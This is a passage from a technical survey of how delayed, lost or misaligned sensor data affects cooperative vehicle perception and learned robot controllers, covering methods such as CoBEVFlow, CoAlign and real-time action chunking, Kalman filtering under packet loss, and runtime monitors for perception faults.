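On simulated data with five frames a second, SyncNet improved the detector's AP by up to 15.6%. With SyncNet, the detector outperformed ego-only detection at delays of up to ten frames, or two seconds. SyncNet counts delay in whole frames, so at this frame rate rounding can leave an error of 100 milliseconds, enough to shift the car in the example by 1.5 metres. Lei and colleagues consider this error minor when the interval between frames is reasonably short.

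### Moving features along the estimated motion

SyncNet regenerates the whole grid, including buildings and parked cars that were already in the right place. CoBEVFlow, introduced in *Asynchrony-Robust Collaborative Perception via Bird's Eye View Flow* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023), moves the existing features without otherwise changing them.

The sender runs a detector on its own features and transmits the detected boxes along with the features inside them. The receiver compares successive messages from that sender and links each box to the nearest one in the next message, provided it lies roughly ahead of or behind the first. This gives a track of positions with timestamps, which need not be evenly spaced. A small network uses the track to predict where the box is now. If the predicted movement for square (h, w) is M, the receiver copies the features there to their new position:

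F̂[h + M₁, w + M₂] = F[h, w]

The table gives AP at a threshold of 0.7 for different average delays. IRV2V is a simulated dataset with irregular timing that the researchers built for this purpose. Where2comm is a fusion method that sends only the most informative squares, and both SyncNet and CoBEVFlow build on it here.

| Method | IRV2V, 0 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms | DAIR-V2X, 0 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms |
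|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-only | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| Late fusion | 75.1 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 53.8 | 46.4 | 46.5 |
| V2X-ViT | 63.0 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 55.6 | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Where2comm | 82.7 | 38.8 | 35.9 | 66.2 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| Where2comm with SyncNet | 82.7 | 54.9 | 53.6 | 66.2 | 58.7 | 58.0 |
| CoBEVFlow | 82.7 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 66.2 | 59.9 | 58.8 |

At a delay of 500 milliseconds, CoBEVFlow keeps half of its lead over ego-only detection in simulation, but on the real recordings in DAIR-V2X the lead shrinks from 7.5 points to 0.1. Delay also lowers Where2comm's accuracy much less on DAIR-V2X, by about 10 points compared with 47 in simulation. About 77% of the vehicles in IRV2V, the simulated dataset, are moving. DAIR-V2X was recorded at intersections, where many cars are probably waiting or parked, which would leave little motion to correct for.

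Yazgan and colleagues later tested CoBEVFlow's published code on DAIR-V2X and found that it deletes everything outside the boxes, although the CoBEVFlow paper describes the background as unaltered. Keeping the background raised AP from 59.7 to 61.1. AP stayed at 61.1 when they also switched off the motion correction, so the method's central idea did not affect AP on these recordings.

Wei and colleagues also tried correcting detected boxes for motion instead of features. On IRV2V, this scored 61.1 with a delay of 300 milliseconds, compared with 23.5 for uncorrected late fusion, and it also beat ego-only detection. At 500 milliseconds, the best version scored 43.8, below ego-only detection. Late fusion needs motion correction even for fairly short delays, and a simple correction isn't enough for long ones.

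### Aligning poses through shared objects

A pose error can be corrected without prediction by comparing objects that both the vehicle and the roadside unit detect. Suppose the ego vehicle detects three parked cars, and the roadside unit's message places each of them 0.6 metres further east. The most likely explanation is that the unit's stated position is off by 0.6 metres. Correcting it aligns all three cars and also corrects the position of a pedestrian behind a van, whom only the roadside unit can detect.

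CoAlign, introduced by Lu, Li and colleagues (2022) in *Robust Collaborative 3D Object Detection in Presence of Pose Errors*, turns this into an optimisation problem. Participants exchange boxes and poses, and the receiver treats boxes that lie close together as the same object. It then looks for the participant poses ξ_j and object poses χ_k that minimise

Σ e_jkᵀ Ω_jk e_jk, where e_jk = z_jk⁻¹ ∘ (ξ_j⁻¹ ∘ χ_k)

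Here z_jk is the pose of object k as participant j detected it, and ξ_j⁻¹ ∘ χ_k is the pose that j should have detected if the current estimates were right. The mismatch e_jk has two components for position on the ground and one for heading. Ω_jk divides each squared component by the variance that j's detector estimated for it, so uncertain boxes count for less. The ego vehicle's pose stays fixed. The calculation has no trained weights, so it does not depend on the errors in any training set.

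On OPV2V, with typical pose errors of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees, CoAlign's alignment cut the median pose error to a quarter of its original value. CoAlign's AP at a threshold of 0.7 was 86.8 with the alignment and 76.8 without it. Late fusion gained much more, rising from 23.9 to 67.2, but remained below ego-only detection, which scored at least 70.3.

Lu and colleagues assume that all participants detected an object at the same moment. If the three cars were instead driving east at 15 metres per second and the message was 200 milliseconds old, their boxes would all be 3 metres too far west. If the receiver still matched the boxes correctly, the optimisation would attribute this offset to an error in the roadside unit's pose and move everything 3 metres east, including the pedestrian, whose position had been correct. The receiver therefore has to correct for motion first or align using only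 stationary objects.

### Correcting finished detections

*CoRA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, in the proceedings of AAAI 2026) uses two branches. One fuses features, which is accurate when the grids line up. The other receives the sender's detection results as a grid of confidence values and box measurements. A displacement shifts these values but does not otherwise change them. A network compares this grid with the ego vehicle's own results and predicts an offset for each square. It then resamples the sender's grid at the shifted positions and gives less weight to squares that do not match the ego vehicle's results. CoRA then pools the boxes from both branches and removes duplicates.

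The researchers tested delay together with pose errors of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees on OPV2V. The figures are average precision at a threshold of 0.7.

| Method | 0 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRA | 65.2 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 36.5 | 35.2 |
| ERMVP, an earlier method | 56.6 | 27.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| Where2comm | 39.0 | 31.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 | 22.9 |

CoRA does best throughout, and Chen and colleagues describe its resilience as far superior. But ego-only detection scores 68.5 on the same data, so with pose errors of this size, a car using CoRA detects less accurately than one using only its own sensors, even without delay. The paper's introduction gives an AP of 86.58 "under extremely adverse conditions", but its results table lists that as the score without any error. On DAIR-V2X, with the same pose errors and no delay, CoRA outperforms ego-only detection,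 scoring 58.0 against 44.6.

The two groups' results for the same methods on OPV2V differ widely. With pose errors of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees, Lu and colleagues report 86.8 for CoAlign and 82.3 for V2X-ViT, while Chen and colleagues report 48.5 and 42.7. Lu and colleagues trained every method with small pose errors, and Chen and colleagues mention no such training. If this difference in training explains the gap, training with realistic errors helps more than any of the correction modules.

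### The Temporal Residual Bottleneck

By 2026 the main question was how far to trust a predicted movement. The Temporal Residual Bottleneck, which Yazgan and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from the old features and limits how much the network can change them.

The receiver takes the latest grid S from a sender and corrects it for the sender's movement since the measurement, which gives the anchor B. A roadside unit doesn't move, so its anchor is S itself. A recurrent network then processes the last four frames, their ages and flags for missing frames, and outputs R, an estimate of what has changed.

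R does not go straight into the features. A further small network receives R, the difference S − B, the difference S − (B + R) and a map of where objects are likely. It compresses these inputs and computes a correction δF, which the system applies as

F̂ = B + G ⊙ δF

The gate G, between 0 and 1, is high only near places where the old grid contained signs of an object. Elsewhere, the anchor passes through almost unchanged. δF is zero everywhere at the start of training, so the network begins with the unmodified old features and learns to change them where that improves detection. Training also penalises corrections that move the features further from their true present values, or that are more than 1.5 times as large as the true change. Yazgan and colleagues say that these measures do not formally guarantee safety.

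The experiments tested average delays of 100, 300 and 500 milliseconds, both fixed and irregular. A second series also deleted contiguous blocks of the sender's grid to imitate bursts of packet loss. The table compares the results with those of LRCP, a 2025 method that corrects for delay within the fusion step, using AP on DAIR-V2X at a threshold of 0.7.

| Delay | LRCP | Residual Bottleneck | LRCP, with burst loss | Residual Bottleneck, with burst loss |
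|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Fixed, 100 ms | 66.4 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| Fixed, 300 ms | 65.2 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Fixed, 500 ms | 60.3 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 62.2 |
| Irregular, 100 ms | 66.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| Irregular, 300 ms | 63.9 | 64.0 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
| Irregular, 500 ms | 61.1 | 63.5 | 60.4 | 62.1 |

The cautious design lowers the score by up to about a point at short delays and raises it by 2 to 3 points at 500 milliseconds. Deleting blocks narrows its lead at 500 milliseconds, so the lead comes from handling delay rather than loss. On OPV2V, the system beat all four methods it was compared with at every delay tested, scoring 79.9 at 500 milliseconds.

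The researchers call the joint test a stress test, not a calibrated channel model, but it may be milder than that name suggests. The listed settings are blocks of 8 by 8 squares in runs of 12. If each message loses one such run, only about 3% of the 100 by 252 grid disappears, which would fit the small drop of 1.1 to 1.4 points.

Pose errors lowered the score more than delay did. With typical pose errors of 0.5 metres and 0.5 degrees on top of an irregular 300-millisecond delay, the score fell by 5.1 points, while increasing the delay from zero to 500 milliseconds lowered it by 2.9. This fits a dataset with many stationary cars, since pose errors shift their apparent positions but delay doesn't.

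Variants tested at 300 milliseconds measured how much the prediction contributes. The anchor alone scored 62.2 and the full system scored 64.0. A perfect correction, calculated from the true present features, scored 66.0, so the system achieves a little under half of the possible gain. Moving features along tracks from human annotations gave 64.5, while using tracks from the system's own detections gave 63.1, which is lower than the full system's score with its cautious correction.

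The paper gives no ego-only score. Comparison with Wei and colleagues' ego-only score of 58.7 on the same dataset suggests a benefit of about 5 points at a 500-millisecond delay, but the two groups trained their detectors separately. Each message is also about 1 MB. Sending one would take about five seconds at the rate Wu and colleagues measured on a real link between vehicles, which is ten times the longest delay in the tests.

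### When the pedestrian stops or turns

All these predictions extrapolate from past motion to the present, so they fail when someone changes course after the last measurement. Xu and colleagues, who developed V2X-ViT, and Yazgan and colleagues evaluated only the detection of vehicles, which change speed and direction less abruptly than pedestrians. Their results don't measure the error for a pedestrian, so it has to be calculated.

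The simplest prediction assumes constant velocity. If the object accelerates at a rate a from the moment of the measurement, the error after a time Δ is

e = ½ · a · Δ²

When the receiver corrects for the delay, doubling the age of the data quadruples the remaining error. For a car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes hard at 8 metres per second squared, that error is 16 centimetres after 200 milliseconds and 4 metres after one second. Without the correction, the error after 200 milliseconds would be almost 3 metres.

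Now suppose the pedestrian is walking at 1.5 metres per second and, just after the measurement, starts to slow down at 3 metres per second squared. She stops half a second later, after another 37.5 centimetres. The table compares leaving her 60-by-60-centimetre box at its old position with moving it at constant velocity.

| Age of data | Error, old position | IoU | Error, constant velocity | IoU |
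|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.14 m | 0.63 | 0.02 m | 0.95 |
| 200 ms | 0.24 m | 0.43 | 0.06 m | 0.82 |
| 300 ms | 0.32 m | 0.31 | 0.14 m | 0.63 |
| 500 ms | 0.38 m | 0.23 | 0.38 m | 0.23 |
| 1 s | 0.38 m | 0.23 | 1.13 m | 0 |

Extrapolation helps for up to half a second, even though its assumption is wrong. After that, it is worse than using the old position. If she makes a right-angle turn with the same acceleration, the error is the same up to half a second and reaches 1.4 metres after a second. CoBEVFlow might also lose track of her, because it links two boxes only if one is ahead of or behind the other.

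The most dangerous case is the reverse, in which she stands at the kerb and steps out just after the measurement. Both methods still place her on the pavement, although with the same acceleration she is 1.1 metres into the road after one second, the longest permitted interval between object messages.

A real system must also estimate her speed, which adds an error proportional to Δ. If it uses two positions 100 milliseconds apart, each typically off by 10 centimetres, the speed estimate is typically off by 1.4 metres per second, nearly her walking speed. Averaging over more frames reduces this noise but makes the estimate slower to reflect a real change in speed.

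The receiver can calculate how wrong its prediction might be. Someone who accelerates at no more than 3 metres per second squared will be within 6 centimetres of the predicted position after 200 milliseconds, and within 1.5 metres after a second, ignoring measurement errors. A planner could keep clear of a circle of that radius, but the systems described here output only a box, without such a margin.

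## Learned control when observations are missing or delayed

A detection error in a moving vehicle affects later inputs, unlike an error on a recording, because it changes the next action and therefore the vehicle's position. Suppose a network steers a car by its front camera, and the image freezes while the car is 20 centimetres left of the lane's centre. The network steers right, and the car moves sideways at 40 centimetres per second. The car reaches the centre after half a second, but the frozen image still shows it on the left, so the network keeps steering right. After three seconds the car is a metre right of the centre, although every steering command suited the image the network received.

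### Hold, zero or predict

When an input is missing, the software can hold the last value, insert zeros or predict the present value. The same options apply when a command is lost on its way to the motors.

When a steering command from a remote computer fails to arrive, a car can either hold the last command or set the steering angle to zero. In a steady crosswind, the car needs a small constant steering angle, so holding the last command keeps it straight and setting the angle to zero lets it drift. But if the lost command would have ended a brief correction, holding the previous one makes the car overshoot, while setting the angle to zero ends the correction on time. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two strategies for linear systems, using the optimal feedback strength for each, and found that neither was always better, even for systems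 with a single variable.

The effect also depends on whether a robot arm's commands are steps ("2 centimetres to the left") or target positions. Repeating a step keeps the arm moving, while repeating a target makes it stop at that target. A zero step stops the arm, but a zero target sends it to the origin of its coordinate system.

Prediction avoids some of these problems because it accounts for the commands already sent. In the lane example, the software includes the car's rightward steering in its calculation, so the predicted position reaches the centre after half a second. *Exploring Optimal Control With Observations at a Cost* (2020) tested this in a simulated car task in which the controller could skip observations. Predicting the missing values with a neural network worked better than carrying the last value forward. The controller also learned faster when its input included the number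 of steps since the last observation.

### How many observations are enough

Prediction errors grow until the next observation arrives. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, calculated how often observations must arrive to keep the average error bounded. In the simplest case, the system has one state variable x and follows

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + w(t), y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

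Here y is the observation, and w and v are random disturbances with variances q and r. If a is greater than 1, any error in the estimate of x grows by that factor at every step. Each observation arrives independently with probability λ, and γ(t) is 1 if it arrives and 0 if not. A Kalman filter predicts x and corrects the prediction whenever an observation arrives. The variance P of its prediction error then follows

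P(t+1) = a²P(t) + q − γ(t) · a²P(t)² / (P(t) + r)

After a loss, the variance is a²P + q. After an arrival it is a²Pr/(P + r) + q, which is always below a²r + q, however large P was before. A single observation therefore repairs any accumulated error, and only long runs of losses can make the average grow without limit. A run of n losses has probability (1 − λ)ⁿ and multiplies the variance by about a²ⁿ. The product of the two shrinks with n only if (1 − λ)a² is less than 1, which gives the critical arrival probability:

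λ > 1 − 1/a²

For a = 1.25, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.5625 = 0.36, so the filter tolerates the loss of almost 64% of observations. For a = 2, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so it tolerates the loss of almost 25%. For systems with several variables, the same formula, with a as the fastest growth factor, gives only a lower limit on the threshold.

A bounded error can still be large. In the paper's example, where a = 1.25, q = 1 and r = 2.5, the variance is 3.2 when every observation arrives. At λ = 0.4, just above the threshold, the average variance is between 16 and 40, according to the paper's bounds. Sinopoli and colleagues also simulated this system on both sides of the threshold, and the errors were about a thousand times smaller above it. They give the arrival probabilities as 0.3 and 0.4 in the text, but the labels in the figure are 0.1 and 0.15, both below the threshold.

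Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, showed that below the threshold the variance still settles into a stable distribution, at any arrival rate above zero. The average of that distribution is infinite because of rare, very long gaps. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) adds that the threshold depends on how the error is measured. For the average absolute error instead of the squared error, the argument above gives a threshold of 1 − 1/a, which is 0.2 for a = 1.25 and 0.5 for a = 2. To estimate how often a robot will leave its safe area, an engineer needs the whole distribution, not just an average.

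The growth factor a applies to one time step, so more frequent observations lower the required arrival probability. If an error doubles every 100 milliseconds and the system sends ten observations a second, each must have a probability of arriving above 75%. At twenty a second, a falls to √2 and the threshold to 50%, provided the extra traffic does not increase losses.

Bursts are much worse than independent losses. In the Gilbert-Elliott model, a burst continues with probability 1 − r at each step, where r is now the probability that the link recovers. By the same argument, r must exceed 1 − 1/a². The link described earlier for the edge of a radio cell loses only 2.8% of packets, but its r is 35%. With one packet per observation, a system with a = 1.25 needs r above 36%, so its average squared error would be unbounded over this link.

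### What learned controllers change

The calculation assumes that the system is linear and that the filter is given the system's equations, the noise levels and a record of which observations arrived. A learned controller may meet none of these assumptions. A network that maps images directly to actions keeps no explicit estimate of its error and may receive no signal that an image is missing. Mud on a lens can also hide the same object in every frame, so the network's observation errors are not simple random noise.

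Knowing which observations are missing matters even in the linear case. After several losses, the filter gives the next observation more weight because its prediction has become unreliable. Sinopoli and colleagues compared it with a filter that always uses the same weight. By their formula, if that weight is the best one for complete data, the fixed-weight filter needs an arrival probability of about 0.45 in the example, while the adjusting filter needs 0.36.

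The theory also treats estimation separately from control, whereas a robot's actions affect what it observes next. An arm that moves the wrong way may turn its wrist camera away from the target. The formula therefore doesn't give a safe loss rate for a learned controller. But if the error grows quickly, even an ideal controller will fail during long gaps. Such fast growth affects balancing robots and drones more than the tracking of road users. For a pedestrian walking at a steady speed, a is 1 and the threshold is zero, although the position error can still reach several metres.

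### Decisions based on delayed observations

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximize reward. It usually models the task as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of the next state, p(s(t+1) | s(t), u(t)), is fixed and depends only on the present state s(t) and the action u(t). In a delayed decision process, the controller receives the state from k steps ago, s(t−k), and s(t−k) and u(t) alone do not determine that probability.

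Suppose a robot moves along a rail in steps of 10 centimetres and should stop at the 30-centimetre mark. Its observations are three steps old, and the latest one places it at zero. If it has received three commands to move right since that observation was taken, it is already at 30 and should stop. If it has received none, it should start moving. A controller that ignores its past commands gets the same input in both cases. If it keeps telling the robot to move right until the observation reads 30, the robot will be at 60.

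The remedy is to add the commands already sent to the observation:

x(t) = ( s(t−k), u(t−k), …, u(t−1) )

This combined state, x(t), has the Markov property. The next state, x(t+1), contains s(t−k+1), whose probabilities depend only on s(t−k) and u(t−k), which are both in x(t). The rest of x(t+1) is the list of commands from x(t), with the first removed and the latest added at the end.

With S possible states, A possible actions and a delay of k steps, there are S · Aᵏ combined states. A robot with 100 positions, three actions and a delay of five steps has 24,300. A neural network can take the commands sent during the delay as additional inputs, so its input grows only in proportion to the delay. An arm with seven numbers per command, a 20-millisecond time step and a 200-millisecond delay needs 70 extra inputs.

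*Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020) extended this to delays that vary. The method stores as many past commands as the longest delay requires and adds the current observation and action delays to the state. When messages arrive out of order, the receiver keeps the most recently sent one and discards the rest.

In Ramstedt and colleagues' simplest simulated task, even a one-step delay made a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, perform almost at random when it received only the delayed observation. It learned the task when it also received the stored commands. Longer delays still made learning difficult because the reward for an action arrives several steps later. Their algorithm, DCAC, uses the fact that an action cannot affect observations until the total delay has passed. It can therefore take old recordings, replace the commands that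 had not yet taken effect with those of the current controller, and learn from the result as if it were new.

DCAC clearly outperformed Soft Actor-Critic at a constant delay of five steps, although both received the stored commands. Another test used delays measured over Wi-Fi between a computer and a flying robot. Most were below 60 milliseconds, with outliers of up to a second. DCAC again did best, but no algorithm learned to control a simulated four-legged "ant". The combined state makes a delayed task a proper decision process, but the task remains harder than the original. The stored commands also have a limit, since they help predict only the robot's own movement.

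Later research dropped some of the assumptions. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) handles delays that the controller cannot measure in advance by having it send a table of future actions, with one row for each possible delay. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) analyses permanently lost observations and shows that the loss rate directly affects how efficiently a controller can learn. It assumes that the controller is told of every loss, so it doesn't cover undetected losses.

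### Robots that plan a second ahead

A controller can also prepare for lost commands by sending several future commands at once. *Stochastic Predictive Control under Intermittent Observations and Unreliable Actions* (2019) describes a buffer next to the motor that stores these planned commands. If a new command is lost, the motor uses the stored one, or receives a zero if the buffer is empty.

Many learned robot controllers now work in a similar way, mainly because they are slow. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, have billions of weights. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites 321 milliseconds per calculation for a version of the OpenVLA model that its developers had optimised for speed. In action chunking, the network outputs a chunk of H actions, and the robot executes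 the first s of them before it switches to a new chunk. Physical Intelligence's VLA model π0.5 outputs chunks of 50 actions spaced 20 milliseconds apart, enough for one second.

A robot that waits for each new chunk of actions has to pause, but if it computes the next chunk while still moving, the new chunk may not fit the old one. For example, the old chunk might move the arm over an obstacle and the new one might move it underneath. Switching halfway then causes a violent jerk, and averaging the two chunks can steer the arm into the obstacle.

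Black and colleagues' real-time chunking makes the new chunk continue the old one. Let d be the number of steps that the calculation takes. The robot will have executed the first d actions of the old plan before the new chunk is ready, so the method fixes these and generates the rest to match. π0.5 produces a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in five rounds. In each round, real-time chunking pushes the result towards the old plan, with a weight for every action i:

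- W = 1 for i < d
- W = c · (eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, where c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)
- W = 0 for i ≥ H − s

With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, the weight is 0.88 for the first action that can still change, 0.19 nine steps later and almost zero at the end of the overlap. The arm therefore follows its existing plan at first but can respond to the new image later in the chunk.

The researchers tested real-time chunking on two-armed robots in six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. The calculation took 97 milliseconds, and the local network added 10 to 20. They then added artificial delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking worked as quickly and reliably as before, while robots that paused for each chunk became steadily slower. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate so strongly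 that the robot's protective stop switched them off.

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) moves this step into training, where the neural network learns to continue from the d actions already fixed. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) includes connection latency in the delay but leaves out delays in the observation itself, so the age of the camera image must be added to get the total delay.

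These results show that a robot can keep moving smoothly despite a delay, but they give less evidence about how fast it reacts to something new. If an object falls over just after the robot has taken an image, the next calculation starts up to s steps later and takes another d steps. With s = 25, the slowest reaction takes 31 steps (0.62 seconds) without added delay and 41 steps (0.82 seconds) with 200 milliseconds added. A person's hand might move in that time, though a shirt on a table would not. The method also requires d ≤ s ≤ H − d, so it can handle delays of at most 25 steps, or half a second.

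### Robot policies with a missing camera

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) directly compared zeros with holding the last image. They tested π0.5 and GR00T, a VLA model from Nvidia, in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. One camera shows the whole scene, and another sits on the robot's wrist. They replaced one camera's images with black frames or repeated its last image. The table shows the results for π0.5 when the fault began at the start of the task and the model also received the arm's joint readings (proprioception).

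| Fault | Task success | Another object moved by over 2 cm | Sustained force above 100 N | Joint speed limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

Holding the last image was worse than substituting zeros on every measure. The cause is probably the same as in the lane example, since the image never shows any progress and the arm keeps moving. For about the first second, the commands under a frozen wrist image were nearly identical to normal ones, but between 2.5 and 4 seconds the two had almost nothing in common. Holding an image may therefore be reasonable for a few lost frames, but the study did not test such short gaps, because its faults lasted until the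 end of the task.

However, when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 2.0% of runs with frozen images and 4.0% with black ones. A frozen image still shows the object in the gripper, which remains accurate as long as the arm holds it.

Proprioception helped mainly when the image was black. Without it, the share of dropped objects after a wrist blackout rose from 4.0% to 28.7% for π0.5 and from 6.7% to 42.7% for GR00T. On a real robot arm that had to put a block into a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten attempts with a black scene camera, but in none without proprioception. Two of the nine successes included contact with something other than the block. With a black or frozen wrist camera, π0.5 failed every time.

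A test without camera faults would have missed this benefit. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) added noise to the arm position reported to eight VLA models, and average success hardly changed, from 93.2% to 93.1%. With working cameras, the models apparently did not need the reading. The same noise did far more harm when added to the position used by the motor controller of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, whose success fell from 96% to 47% at an error of 2 centimetres.

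The same benchmark varied how often the robot executes commands, from 5 to 100 times a second. The models had trained at 20 times a second. π0.5's average success rate fell from 96.9% to 84.6%, and another model, Cosmos Policy, fell from 97.3% to 41.9%. Extra training on changed camera views did not help with this fault, which leaves the images intact. When commands reached the arm in a slightly rotated coordinate system, X-VLA, which outputs target positions, scored 96.8%, while the other models scored between 46% and 78%. Cui and colleagues suggest that errors add up when a model outputs incremental movements, whereas a fixed target lets the arm correct itself.

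A robot's success can also depend on what fills a gap in an image. *VLA-Trace* (2026) edited the images given to π0.5 to remove the object it was supposed to pick up. Success fell from 95.8% to 23.0% when a black patch covered the object, and to 7.8% when matching background replaced it. Covering the robot's own arm with a black patch had almost no effect (95.0%), but replacing the arm with background lowered success to 47.6%. A black patch still shows where something is, while realistic background makes the place look empty. Filling gaps with plausible images could therefore do more harm than leaving them visible.

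A remedy that keeps a robot working through a fault also gives it more opportunity to do damage. Suh and colleagues tried two remedies, training with black images and replacing the faulty camera's features. Both raised task success in some conditions, but in others the arm touched or moved surrounding objects more often.

### Driving tests in which the car reacts

Closed-loop driving tests let the perception network control a simulated car, so an error affects everything that follows. Most research on cooperative driving uses CARLA, an open-source simulator. Many of these tests report a driving score, which *LACO* (2026), a paper on communication between self-driving cars, defines as

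DS = RC × (1 − IP)

RC is the percentage of the route completed, and IP is a penalty for collisions, red-light violations and leaving the lane. A car that completes the route with a penalty of 0.4 scores 60, the same as a car that stops after 60% of the route with no penalty, even though the first car may have hit someone. Results should therefore list collisions and completed routes separately.

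*Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (2024) measured detection, the prediction of other vehicles' movements, and driving under the same faults. All three worsened as the delay increased. At 600 milliseconds, the driving score of the paper's own system, CoDriving, was 64% higher than that of other ways of sharing data, which had fallen to about the level of a car without shared data. With position errors of 0.6 (standard deviation), CoDriving's driving score was 47% higher than that of the car on its own. The paper states that at extreme delays CoDriving still does better than that car in prediction and driving, but doesn't claim this for detection. Shared data may therefore still improve driving when it no longer improves the detection score.

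*AutoCast* (2021) measured safety more directly, using metrics including crashes, near misses and the smallest distance between two vehicles. Sharing observations made driving safer in three scenarios with hidden vehicles, even though the simulated radio link lost some messages. Every scenario included these losses, so the results do not show how much harm they caused.

The way a test injects a fault also matters. *Select2Drive* (2025) adds up the delays in a cooperative system. Processing at the sender takes 44 milliseconds, waiting for the radio channel takes 30, and fusion and planning in the receiving car take 24, for a total of about 98 milliseconds, excluding transmission time. To simulate packet loss, the paper replaces the received features with random noise, which resembles silent corruption more than loss.

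### Whether a fall in mAP predicts a fall in safety

The CoDriving results suggest that detection scores are a useful warning within one system, since detection and driving deteriorated together as delays grew. They are much weaker evidence for comparing different systems or faults, because they are further removed from the physical outcome than task success is, and even task success was a poor guide to physical harm in Suh and colleagues' tests. When the wrist camera's images were black, GR00T succeeded in 8% of runs and exceeded a joint speed limit in 3%. When the images were frozen, it succeeded in none and exceeded the limit in 82%.

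This is partly because mAP doesn't depend on when the errors occur. Suppose two detectors process ten frames a second, and a pedestrian is visible for five seconds of a recording. The first detector misses her in every fifth frame, and the second misses her only in the first ten. Both detect her in 40 of 50 frames, so if their false alarms and confidence values are also the same, they have the same AP.

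Suppose each detector controls a car travelling at 50 km/h that is 20 metres away when she appears. At a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 12 metres to stop. If the planner brakes at the first detection, the car with the first detector travels for at most a tenth of a second, or 1.4 metres, before braking, and stops in time. The other car travels 14 metres before braking and hits her at about 35 km/h.

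## Detecting that an input can no longer be trusted

A car whose detector misses a pedestrian for a second might still avoid hitting her if its planner receives a warning that the detector is unreliable. A runtime monitor checks inputs or outputs while the system operates and issues such warnings. Some monitors check only how the data arrived, while others examine its content.

### Checks on delivery

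A receiver can use sequence numbers and a timeout to detect lost messages without examining their content. The right timeout depends on the link. Suppose a roadside unit sends ten messages a second and the car raises an alarm when three in a row fail to arrive. If losses are independent, the alarm goes off about once every 28 hours at a 1% loss rate. At the 38% that Wu and colleagues measured on a real link, it goes off about every three seconds, too often to be useful.

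Timestamps reveal data that arrives late. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025) defines the staleness of a camera image as

s = T_on-time − T_current

where T_current is the capture time of the newest image received and T_on-time is the capture time that would match the latest data from the other sensors. If the newest image is 200 milliseconds too old, the LiDAR points no longer line up with the objects in it. The check fails if the clocks disagree or if the timestamp records something other than the moment of capture.

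Checksums detect accidental damage in transit, but anyone who deliberately alters a message can compute a new checksum for it. A digital signature prevents this because the sender computes it from the message and a secret key, and the receiver verifies it with a matching public key. If the signed data includes the time of capture, the receiver can also recognise an old message that an attacker has resent. Neither a checksum nor a valid signature shows that the sender's data was correct.

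### Checks on content

A plausibility check compares the data with physical limits. If two reports 100 milliseconds apart give positions for a pedestrian that are 3 metres apart, she would have to be moving at 108 km/h, so at least one report is wrong. In the earlier example of the LiDAR in spray, this check would detect the jump in the van's measured distance from 40 metres to 15 but accept every later frame.

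Comparing sensors can expose a persistent error. Fusion networks that weight sensors by estimated reliability make a similar comparison internally, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) points out that such networks can mask a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. A separate monitor can compare the sensors' results before fusion.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) tested this in a scenario with a deer on the road. The camera and LiDAR detectors missed the deer, but the radar detector located it, and the disagreement triggered an alarm. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. Ten runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, though. A monitor that raised a false alarm in a quarter of such runs would have about a 6% chance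 of raising none in ten.

The deer example also shows a weakness of majority voting. Two of the three detectors reported a clear road, so a vote would have rejected the only correct result. If all three had missed the deer, there would have been no disagreement to detect.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution scores estimate how much an input differs from the training data. One common method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. An autoencoder trained on images of clear mornings usually reconstructs an image of a snowy night badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is also unlike those used to train the perception network.

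The score needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, set one for a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Its perception network had trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. They counted a perception fault when the estimated position was off by more than 1.3 metres or the heading by more than 7 degrees. From each calibration run with a fault, they took the score at the moment of the first fault, and they set the threshold so that only a small share δ of these scores fell below it. The probability of missing a fault in a new run is then at most

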